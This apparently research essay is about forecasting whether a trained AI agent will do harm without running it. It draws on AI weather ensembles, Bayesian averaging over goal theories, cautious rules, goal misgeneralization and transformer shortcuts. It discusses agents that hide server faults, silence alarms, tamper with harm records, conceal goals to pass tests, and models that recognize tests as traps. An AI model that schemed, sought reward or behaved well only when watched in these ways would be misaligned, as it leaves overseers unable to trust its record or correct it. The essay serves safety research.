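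Newer models produce an ensemble, and many train on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares the whole range of forecasts with what happened. For two forecasts a and b and an outcome x, the score is

(|a − x| + |b − x|)/2 − |a − b|/2

and lower is better. In the storm example, a network that always outputs 5 mm twice gets a score of 5. A network that picks 0 or 10 mm at random each time gets 2.5 on average, because the second term rewards it for variety. According to Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, ECMWF trained its AI ensemble with a loss of this type, using two forecasts at a time.

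That ensemble, AIFS ENS, has run alongside the physics-based one since 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported at the launch that it was over 10 times faster than the physics-based ensemble and used about 1,000 times less energy, although its grid cells are 31 km wide. NOAA introduced a single-forecast model, AIGFS, and an ensemble, AIGEFS, in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) gives early results for both, and CDO Magazine (2026) and ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) report how much computing power they need.

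| AI system | Compared with the physics-based system | Cost relative to the physics-based system |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | Scores up to 25% better, in tests from 1 to 15 days ahead | About a thousandth of the energy |
| AIGFS (NOAA) | Comparable forecasts | As little as 0.3% of the computing |
| AIGEFS (NOAA) | 18 to 24 more hours of skill | 9% of the computing |

With an extra 24 hours of skill, a five-day forecast is about as good as the older system's four-day forecast. NOAA also combines its AI and physics-based ensembles into a 62-member ensemble, which did better than either alone in initial tests. Germany's weather service has run its own AI model since September 2025, and *AICON* (2026) reports improvements for most surface variables in the first few days.

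AI models do not forecast every variable better than physics-based models. Lang and Magnusson found that the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting wind speed 10 meters above the ground, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports the same result at every lead time it examined. Both comparisons predate the May 2026 upgrade of the two systems.

Most learned weather models don't solve the physical equations, but they still predict the weather step by step. AIFS ENS, for example, takes 60 six-hour steps to reach day 15. The intermediate steps are harmless because a simulated storm can't cause a real flood. A network that predicted the server agent's state every ten minutes would be more of a concern. It would skip most of the agent's individual operations, but it would still pass through the main stages of a plan to silence an alarm, and it might need something like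 the agent's reasoning to get from each stage to the next.

### Missing butterflies

Before trusting a learned weather model, a forecaster can check whether tiny errors grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues made very small changes to the starting conditions of several models. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but in the AI models they grew at the same modest rate whatever their initial size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that errors spread correctly to larger scales but did not grow rapidly at first.

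Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested the idea on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, with long time steps, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. When they trained the same type of network on all the variables with short steps, it showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

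Pangu-Weather, an AI model that comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed faster error growth, more like that of a physics-based model, but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Some of this loss could have a simpler cause: the one-hour version uses its own output as input 24 times as often, and each step can add an error.

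This suggests that a predictor that never represents an agent's small steps could forecast its broad behavior better than one that does. But it could be overconfident about individual jobs. If changing one word in a log file can make the server agent hide a fault instead of repairing it, a predictor with no butterfly effect might give nearly the same forecast for both versions of the file.

### Forecasting storms that the model has never seen

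A laboratory most wants to know about harms worse than any on record, and one experiment on cyclones tested almost exactly this. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data and then asked it to forecast some. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that advances in six-hour steps, and trained it on several versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

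- the full data;
- the data without any sample containing a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5, which removed a quarter of the samples;
- the data without a random quarter of the samples, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its center is lower, and Category 5 meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals. The models trained on the full data or with random removals forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When these models started from a storm already stronger than anything in their training data, they forecast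 that it would weaken.

The ordinary scores did not reveal the failure. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones, and the models trained without strong storms still forecast the paths of the Category 5 cyclones about as well as the others. A laboratory could have the same problem with a predictor trained on agents that did only minor damage. Its damage forecasts could match every record of those agents and still be far too low for a more capable agent.

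The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin did much better. They forecast that the unseen storms in that basin would intensify, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. A predictor may therefore be able to forecast a harm that is new for one type of agent if its training data shows the same process producing that harm in another type. Examples of similar damage from a different cause may not help.

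More recent tests on extremes look better for AI. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2026 that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that those models forecast only an average. Even a perfect forecast of the average understates the days that turn out to be extreme, just as 3.5 is the right average for a die but too low for a roll of six.

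AI ensembles avoid this problem. In the tests by Wessel and colleagues, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperatures three days ahead, and 9% to 17% of heat records were hotter than all its runs, compared with 39% to 45% for ECMWF's. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI ensembles kept their lead when heat and cold went beyond past records, but lost some of it for wind. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of 41 cases from the 2025 cyclones, but still forecast peak winds that were too weak.

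These results are consistent with the removal experiment. A record temperature in London can be ordinary in Madrid, so a model's training data may include many similar days from elsewhere, but Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide. Both versions of FourCastNet forecast an average, yet the one trained on the full data handled the same storms much better.

A model can also fail because of changes that aren't extreme. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which supplies the starting conditions for AIFS ENS. ECMWF found that the existing AI model did worse with the new conditions, so it had to replace both systems on the same day. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a forecaster learned from and those it now faces. For the server agent, a new log file format might be enough to cause such a shift.

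### Daily scores, reactions and archives

Weather forecasters owe much of their calibration to constant feedback. ECMWF starts a new AIFS ENS forecast four times a day, and within 15 days it can compare the whole forecast with the actual weather at thousands of places. The company Brightband scores AI and physics-based models daily in its public *Operational WeatherBench*.

Forecasters can use such comparisons to correct an ensemble. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's physics-based runs, which improved the CRPS by 14% for forecasts three days ahead and cut the share of heat records that exceeded every run to between 9% and 16%. But the correction went too far at the extremes, where records happened 48% more often than forecast before it and 28% less often than forecast after it.

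A laboratory gets far less feedback about goals than a weather forecaster gets about the weather, because each training plan yields one agent and no instrument measures that agent's goal directly. The laboratory could train many small agents and score its forecasts on those. It could also check forecasts of common failures quickly if its agents do thousands of jobs a day. Forecasts of rare, serious harm are harder to check. The Brier score, a common score for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true probability is q, a forecast of p worsens the average score by (p − q)². A forecaster who reports one in 100,000 when the truth is one in 1,000 therefore adds less than a millionth of a point to the average score per job.

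The record of outcomes can also be wrong. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of weather models can reverse when researchers change only the dataset they treat as the truth. If an agent hides the harm it does, predictors that rated it safe will score better against the laboratory's records than those that predicted the harm.

Weather also doesn't react to forecasts. Suppose a laboratory forecasts that its server agent will fail in a share p of jobs, and customers respond with extra checks that bring the actual rate to 0.02 − p/2. A forecast of 2% then leads to a rate of 1%. The laboratory can allow for this by forecasting about 1.3%, which is still correct after the customers respond. This doesn't work against an agent that reads the forecast and acts to make it wrong. If the agent fails in 5% of jobs when the forecast is below 3%, and in 1% otherwise, no published forecast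 can be right. The laboratory could keep the forecast secret, but a capable agent might work out roughly what it is.

The last difference is that a new kind of agent has no record of past behavior. Weather models learn from decades of records, and ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a new reconstruction of more than 75 years of weather. A laboratory can use records of earlier agents instead. The experiment with ocean basins suggests that those records may help if the new agent's failures come from the same processes. They will help less if greater ability makes new kinds of harm possible.

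Physics-based weather models can also simulate a storm stronger than any observed because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, their equations apply beyond the historical record just as they do within it. The closest equivalent to those equations for an agent is the exact arithmetic that turns its weights and inputs into actions, and carrying out that arithmetic step by step means running the agent.

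## Bayesian posteriors over theories of what the agent wants

A laboratory can also describe an agent by the agent's goals. "This agent wants a green dashboard" is far shorter than a list of billions of parameters, and it supports forecasts about jobs the agent has never done. Since the laboratory doesn't know which theory of the agent's goals is true, it can keep several, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and average their forecasts.

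### Averaging over three goals

The server laboratory might consider three classes of learned goal. The candidate could have the intended goal of healthy servers or the proxy goal of a green dashboard. It could also be reward-seeking, meaning it does whatever it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. The laboratory gives these classes prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

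The laboratory then trains a small pilot agent on the same plan, and assumes for now that the candidate will learn the same class of goal. In one test, the dashboard is green but the log shows that a server is failing. The pilot closes the job without repairing anything. The likelihood of a theory is the probability of this result if the theory is true. An agent with the intended goal might overlook the log, so the laboratory puts that likelihood at 0.2. An agent that cares about the dashboard would nearly always close the job, so its likelihood is 0.9. A reward-seeking agent would close the job if it believed the grader checks only the dashboard, so the laboratory uses 0.5.

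Bayes' rule turns these numbers into posterior probabilities:

P(theory | evidence) = P(evidence | theory) × P(theory) ÷ P(evidence)

P(evidence) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the theories, which here is 0.47.

| Goal class | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.1% |
| Proxy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 5% |
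| Reward-seeking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 2% |

The last column is the laboratory's estimate of how often an agent of each class would do serious harm in customers' jobs. The forecast, known as the posterior predictive, weights these rates by the posteriors:

P(harm | evidence) = sum over theories of P(harm | theory) × P(theory | evidence)

This gives about 3.3%, up from 2.0% before the test, and no part of the calculation follows the candidate's thoughts.

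A forecast about many jobs has to use the probability for all the jobs together under each theory, and then average those probabilities, as in the example of the agent's repair and hiding plans. On these figures, the chance of 100 jobs without serious harm is about 22%.

In the Scientist AI proposal, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. Bengio and colleagues also give a safety reason for averaging over theories. If two theories explain the records equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, ordinary training could select either. A network that approximates the posterior should keep both and output an intermediate risk.

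### A cautious rule

An average can still understate a danger if the correct theory predicts it and most of the others don't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, where several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is correct. Their solution is to follow the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They require plausibility because some theory will predict disaster whatever the agent does.

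A simple version for the server laboratory is to take the highest failure rate among goal classes with a posterior probability above 10%. All three classes qualify, so the forecast becomes 5%.

The paper's rule ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ probability of staying in the set however much data arrives. As long as it stays, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true one. The guarantee holds even when the kind of data changes over time, but it requires a very low α. If the true theory is that the agent seeks reward, and that theory has a prior of 0.2, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.01.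 At an α of 0.1, the guaranteed probability is below 50%.

An experiment tested the rule on a simple gambling game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and the game "exploded" if a payoff was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories of the payoffs, few enough to calculate every posterior exactly. With α near 0, the rule blocked almost every choice, so the game rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few choices and the game often exploded. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, although the plain average has no comparable guarantee.

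The cautious rule can forecast less harm than the average does. If an agent has a 95% chance of having the intended goal and a 5% chance of having one that leads to harm in every job, the average forecast is about 5.1%, but a rule that ignores classes below 10% gives 0.1%. The cautious rule's forecast also depends on how the laboratory groups the goals. Twenty harmful goals with a probability of 1% each would all fall below the threshold, but as a single class they would hold 20% and determine the forecast. Grouping doesn't affect the average in this way, so a laboratory would do well to calculate both forecasts.

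### The coin that the agent ignored

The priors in the example were invented. To set real ones, a laboratory could start with experiments on which goals agents learn. The best-known of these used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

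The share of coins collected is a poor measure of what such an agent wants. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Collecting the coin is almost equally likely under both theories, so by Bayes' rule it is very weak evidence for either.

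When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, as if its goal were simply to move right rather than to reach the end of the level. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions, and a forecaster who listed only "coin" and "end of the level" as possible goals would have missed this.

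The agents went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. This suggests that the server laboratory could lower its prior on the proxy by adding some jobs with faulty dashboards to the training data.

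How many it would need is less clear. In a maze where the cheese was always somewhere near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the corner unless that region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The reward didn't favor color over shape, so a forecaster would also have to know the network's biases. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. For example, agents rewarded only for opening chests learned to collect keys, even when they already had more than they could use.

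### Counting goals

Some writers have tried to estimate priors for future agents by counting the possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument for scheming in a 2023 report. A schemer behaves well in training so that it can later gain power and use it for its own goal. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while very few goals match what the developers intended.

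Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives false predictions elsewhere. There are far more ways for a network to fit its training examples and fail on new ones than to do well on both, but trained networks usually generalize. One answer is that researchers spent years finding methods that make networks generalize, and nobody has had similar practice at preventing scheming. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the counting argument, claiming only that schemers are numerous enough to deserve a substantial probability.

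Belrose and Pope seem right about the strict version, because it amounts to giving every goal the same prior, so the result depends on how the forecaster divides up the goals. With one intended goal and 999 long-term ones, scheming has a prior of 99.9%, but this falls to 50% if the forecaster treats the long-term goals as a single class. Weighting goals by description length could reverse the conclusion. If each long-term goal takes 15 more bits to describe than the intended one, all 999 together have only about 3% of the intended goal's prior probability. But nobody knows how many bits a trained network needs to represent either kind of goal, so this doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Measuring how much of the network's weight space each kind of goal occupies, as in the theory of phases, would be more relevant than counting goals.

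### Goals that training selects

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat an AI's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high-scoring behavior. To forecast which motivations an AI will have, they consider how well each would have done in training and combine this with a prior, which they compare to Bayesian inference.

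For many motivations, a forecaster can predict how well an AI will score in training without working out its actions. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it is competent and understands its situation, it will try to score well in training so that it keeps its influence afterwards and can make more paperclips. We can predict this without knowing how it will write any particular program.

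Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in their basic model:

- fitness-seeking, which aims at reward or at something else closely tied to keeping influence;
- scheming, which treats influence as a means to a long-term goal;
- a kludge, or patchwork, of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward.

The intended motivation earns the highest score in training only if the scoring is perfect. An agent that wants healthy servers will pass up points that it could earn by exploiting a faulty dashboard. Mallen and Shlegeris think the intended motivation could still survive, because real training stops well short of perfect scores. Current models often finish training without trying some cheats that would have raised their scores. Mallen and Shlegeris also list reasons why the prior might favor one motivation over another. For example, fitness-seeking and scheming may be simple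 to represent because one motivation covers every situation, while a patchwork of motivations may be faster to run.

If two classes of goals produce the same behavior throughout training, their relative probability stays at its prior value until a test distinguishes them. Mallen and Shlegeris mention "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking AI takes the offer, while one that wants to keep its influence declines it to avoid discovery.

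The behavioral selection model accounts for final scores but not the order of events in training. The order matters because an AI that gets caught cheating early may never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model also leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them, which could be the largest influence. These omissions matter most for very capable agents. For a near-term server agent, the model is a reasonable way to decide which goal classes to include.

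### Evidence of reward-seeking

More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured one of these goal classes directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

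A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An agent that cared only about honesty, or only about the task, would have behaved the same way whichever one graders rewarded. The researchers found a similar trend in choices of coding style, which have nothing to do with ethics. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, while its choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

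This is good evidence that a laboratory should raise its prior on reward-seeking when a plan includes a lot of reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about how far to raise that prior for a finished product, because developers normally add safety training. Reward-seeking also depends on context. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on particular kinds of input, so the laboratory might need separate priors for jobs that resemble training tasks and jobs that don't.

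### From a goal to a forecast

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. We can take the physical stance and use the system's construction and the laws of physics, or take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates when each is useful. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better choice. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. A mechanical description of the Go program AlphaGo would mostly be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

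Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. Their method compares how well two sets of theories explain the system's behavior. One set describes the system as a device, with a table that gives its response to each input. The other describes it as an agent that usually takes the best action for some goal but occasionally makes a mistake. Langosco and colleagues applied the method to paths through a small grid. A path that led competently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while one that got stuck after its starting point moved had only a 7% probability. The method can therefore separate an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, although *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small grid worlds.

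Different goals can explain the same behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in principle. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) narrows the interpretations by requiring that the beliefs we attribute to a system update by Bayes' rule as it receives new inputs. Mallen and Shlegeris note that we could describe any behavior as a collection of tiny goals, one for each situation. Such a list would fit every past job without helping to predict the next one. A goal is useful for forecasting only if a short description of it covers many situations.

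Predicting an agent's exact actions from its goal takes a lot of work, because the forecaster has to find which actions serve the goal best. Orseau and colleagues had to solve the route-finding problem for every possible goal before they could calculate a likelihood. *Stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) describes a chess model with a similar requirement. It calculates the probability of each move a human player might make from the player's skill profile and the values that strong chess programs give to the available moves, so someone has to run a chess program to use it.

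Predicting the result of a chess game takes only two numbers. Chess players have Elo ratings based on their past games, and the expected score of a player who is rated d points above an opponent is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should score about 0.91 per game. The formula works even if the two have never met, and no one has to foresee a single move.

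Yudkowsky developed this point from a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that no one could write that story. Arbital explains why we can still be confident about the outcome, using an imaginary program called RandomBlue. It picks each move at random, with the same probabilities that an observer would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that surprises the observer is probably a good one they had missed if Deep Blue made it, but a blunder if RandomBlue did.

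Simulating an agent loosely can make it seem much less capable than it is. Suppose a server job requires ten correct steps, and a forecaster gives each correct step a probability of 0.5. A predictor that samples the steps one at a time will finish the job about once in 1,000 tries, but a capable agent might finish it almost every time. A language model playing a much more capable agent could make the same mistake, guessing realistically at every step but greatly underestimating what the agent can achieve.

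The chess argument helps less with forecasting harm than with forecasting success. If a very capable agent wants a green dashboard, we can predict that the dashboard will usually be green. Whether the agent deletes backups depends on how well that works for turning the dashboard green, just as Deep Blue might or might not sacrifice its queen on the way to a win. The laboratory can learn something about this by studying the jobs instead of the agent. If a harmful shortcut is the easiest route in 10% of jobs, and an agent with the proxy goal takes such shortcuts half the time, its failure rate is 5%. But a more capable agent may find harmful shortcuts or safe routes that the laboratory missed.

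### Agents that behave well when watched

An agent that conceals its goal would undermine this method, because it would choose its behavior to make the evidence fit the wrong theory. Suppose the laboratory gives the intended goal a prior of 0.5, an openly pursued proxy 0.4 and a concealed harmful goal 0.1. An agent with the intended goal passes each test with probability 0.99, one with the open proxy passes with probability 0.5, and the concealing agent always passes. After 20 passes, the open proxy has almost no probability left, the intended goal has about 0.80, and the concealed goal has about 0.20. The probability of the concealed harmful goal has about doubled, because the tests nearly ruled out the open proxy and the concealing agent passes slightly more reliably than the agent with the intended goal.

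Models can already recognize some tests. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model identified a stated grader preference as a trap and did what it thought the real graders wanted. So they changed the models' beliefs by training them on fake documents instead of describing the grader in the prompt. In an online discussion, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said that this might not work on future models that are better at noticing false information. A laboratory that relied on this method would then get less evidence from it as its agents became more dangerous.

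The 2024 paper on cautious rules discusses a closely related problem. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative probability stays constant. If the records become wrong, the new data will favor the theory about records, because the data come from the records. Bengio and colleagues respond by setting α low enough to keep both theories in the plausible set. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the cautious rule can warn of the first attempt. This also helps with a concealing agent, but only if the laboratory included the theory and gave it a high enough prior.

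### When no theory is right

The guarantees for the cautious rule assume that the true theory is on the list. The server agent could have a mixture of goals, or a goal nobody thought of. *What goals will AIs have?* includes the possibility that an agent learns an unintended version of its written goals and so is aligned in some ways but not others. None of the three classes in the server example covers this.

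More data can make such a mistake worse. Suppose the laboratory repeats its test 1,000 times, and the pilot ignores the failing server 350 times. The intended-goal theory predicted 200 times, the proxy theory 900 and the reward-seeking theory 500. The intended-goal and reward-seeking theories both missed by 150, but Bayes' rule makes reward-seeking about 1.6 million times as probable as the intended goal. The average and the cautious rule would then both forecast a failure rate of 2%, because nearly all the probability would be on reward-seeking, even though it doesn't fit the results.

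The laboratory could catch this error by checking the leading theory on its own. If the pilot ignored failing servers half the time, 1,000 tests would almost never produce a count as low as 350. A theory that fits every test and is wrong only about customers' jobs is much harder to catch. In their more recent paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues say that an honest predictor can still have a mistaken posterior if it has too little data, a bad prior or the wrong set of theories. Their safety guarantees cover deliberate or coordinated underestimates of harm, but not honest errors of this kind.

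### Likelihoods that require running agents

The most accurate way to find a likelihood may be to build the agent that the theory describes. Langosco and colleagues mention training an agent to pursue a chosen goal, then running it to see how often it behaves as observed, but they reject this option because it would take too much computation. It would also be the wrong method for a cautious laboratory trying to avoid running one candidate agent, because the laboratory would have to create an agent with each goal on its list, including the most harmful.

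They also describe a common shortcut, which makes the probability of a course of action proportional to e^R, where R is the reward it would earn under the theory's goal. This requires no trained agent. But turning e^R into a probability means adding it up over every possible course of action, which is feasible on a small grid and infeasible for a server job with thousands of steps. Calculating the best actions for each goal, as Orseau and colleagues do, is also impractical for the server agent, because it would take a planner about as capable as the candidate itself.

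Rough likelihoods may be good enough for an aggregate forecast. In the server example, changing the proxy's likelihood from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 3.3% to 2.7%, and changing the likelihood for reward-seeking from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it to 3.6%. The failure rates of the goal classes matter much more. If agents with the proxy goal do serious harm in 0.5% of jobs instead of 5%, the forecast falls to 0.7%. A laboratory should therefore spend most of its effort estimating how often each kind of agent does harm, though it will also be most tempted to run an agent when making these estimates.

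Bengio and colleagues plan to have a neural network estimate the likelihoods. The laboratory would then no longer have to simulate an agent for each theory, unless the network itself had learned to run such simulations. Using a network would also favor coarse theories, because detailed ones are harder to evaluate with limited computation.

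## Amortized inference and whether a learned shortcut hides a simulation

The neural network that Bengio and colleagues want to use would rely on amortized inference, which means developers would do most of the computing once, during training, as with the learned weather models. A laboratory could then get a forecast for a candidate agent in a fraction of a second. Whether this avoids running an agent depends on how the developers produced the training data and on what the network computes when it makes a forecast.

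### How amortized inference works

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper on the Scientist AI uses the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but harder to estimate how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because the second estimate depends on every other possible cause of wet grass.

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, a sprinkler independently runs on 10%, and nothing else wets the grass. The grass is then wet on 28% of mornings, and the chance that it rained is 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.71. With 30 possible causes instead of two, an exact calculation might have to cover about a billion combinations. Amortized inference replaces that calculation with the following steps:

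1. Use a model of the world to simulate a million nights, recording the causes and the result each time.
2. Turn the records into pairs, each with a question ("The grass is wet. Did it rain?") and an answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).
3. Train a network to output a probability for each question, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its output and the answer.
4. Give the network a new question, which it answers in one forward pass.

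About 280,000 of the simulated mornings have wet grass, and it rained before 200,000 of those. The average penalty for this question is lowest when the network outputs 0.71, so training pushes its output toward the right probability without anyone adding up the probabilities of the causes.

Bengio and colleagues propose more elaborate training objectives, but the principle is the same. They point out that developers can keep generating pairs, so computing power, rather than the supply of data, limits the network's accuracy. But this accuracy is only relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong about how agents behave, training on more pairs will make the network reproduce those mistakes more precisely.

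### Moving the simulation into training

For the server laboratory, a question would be a training plan and a description of a job, and the answer would be whether the job ended in serious harm. Some method is needed to produce those answers.

The laboratory could train 5,000 small agents on different plans and run each on 2,000 jobs, for a total of 10 million runs. Testing one candidate by random sampling took about 300,000 runs in the earlier example, so the predictor saves runs only if the laboratory uses it on more than 33 candidates. The laboratory may still prefer this method because the small agents could be too weak to do much damage. If it already has records of earlier agents, it doesn't need new runs.

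The answers could also come from a world model, as in the example of the grass. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the advantages of this with Go. The rules fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo surpassed the best humans by training on games it generated from the rules. Generating those games also required players, so AlphaGo played against itself. A world model that generates realistic records of server agents may likewise have to simulate those agents.

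Bengio and colleagues say that generated data is especially useful for situations that are rare in real data but critical for safety. For the server laboratory, those are cases in which a capable agent does serious harm. Developers who followed this advice with a detailed world model could simulate dangerous agents far more often than ordinary testing would.

A coarse world model could avoid running an agent at any stage. It might draw a goal class at random and then draw the number of failures from a rough rate for that class. But the network could then learn only what those rough rates imply, so it would do the Bayesian calculation quickly without adding new knowledge about agents.

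### Shortcuts through many steps

A network trained only on questions and answers might learn a regularity that makes the agent's reasoning unnecessary, or it might learn to reproduce that reasoning. The number of layers doesn't show which it learned, because a network with few layers can reproduce a process with many steps.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this with finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. One example is an alarm that switches between on and off whenever someone presses a button. Suppose someone may or may not press the button at each of 100 moments. To find out whether the alarm is on at the end, we could update its state 100 times, or we could count the presses and check whether the total is odd or even. A transformer can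 do the second in one layer, because it can add up the presses at all 100 positions at once.

Most automata have no trick this simple, but there is a method that works for all of them. Suppose a server can be healthy, faulty or down. A "fault" input makes a healthy server faulty and takes a faulty one down. A "repair" input makes a faulty server healthy and has no effect on the other two states. For the inputs fault, repair, fault, fault, we can work out what each pair does from every starting state, then combine the pairs:

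| Starting state | Effect of "fault, repair" | Effect of "fault, fault" | Effect of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Down | Down |
| Faulty | Down | Down | Down |
| Down | Down | Down | Down |

This takes two rounds of combining instead of four steps. Each round halves the number of pieces, so 100 inputs take seven rounds and 100,000 inputs take 17. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the result to automata whose transitions carry weights, such as probabilities. The server agent that planned either to repair faults or to hide them was a process of this kind. A network could therefore take about six rounds to find the agent's chance of getting through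 50 steps, without following any particular run.

A shortcut like this probably doesn't run the automaton on Chalmers's account of implementation, which requires each state to cause the next. The shortcut works out what each stretch of inputs would do from every state, including states the server never enters, and no part of it passes through the server's actual states in order.

The method is practical only when there are few states, because more states require a wider network. An agent that can remember just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. A network could use such a shortcut for one simple aspect of an agent, such as whether it has permission to delete files. To use it for the whole agent, the network would first need a much coarser description of the agent, which may not exist.

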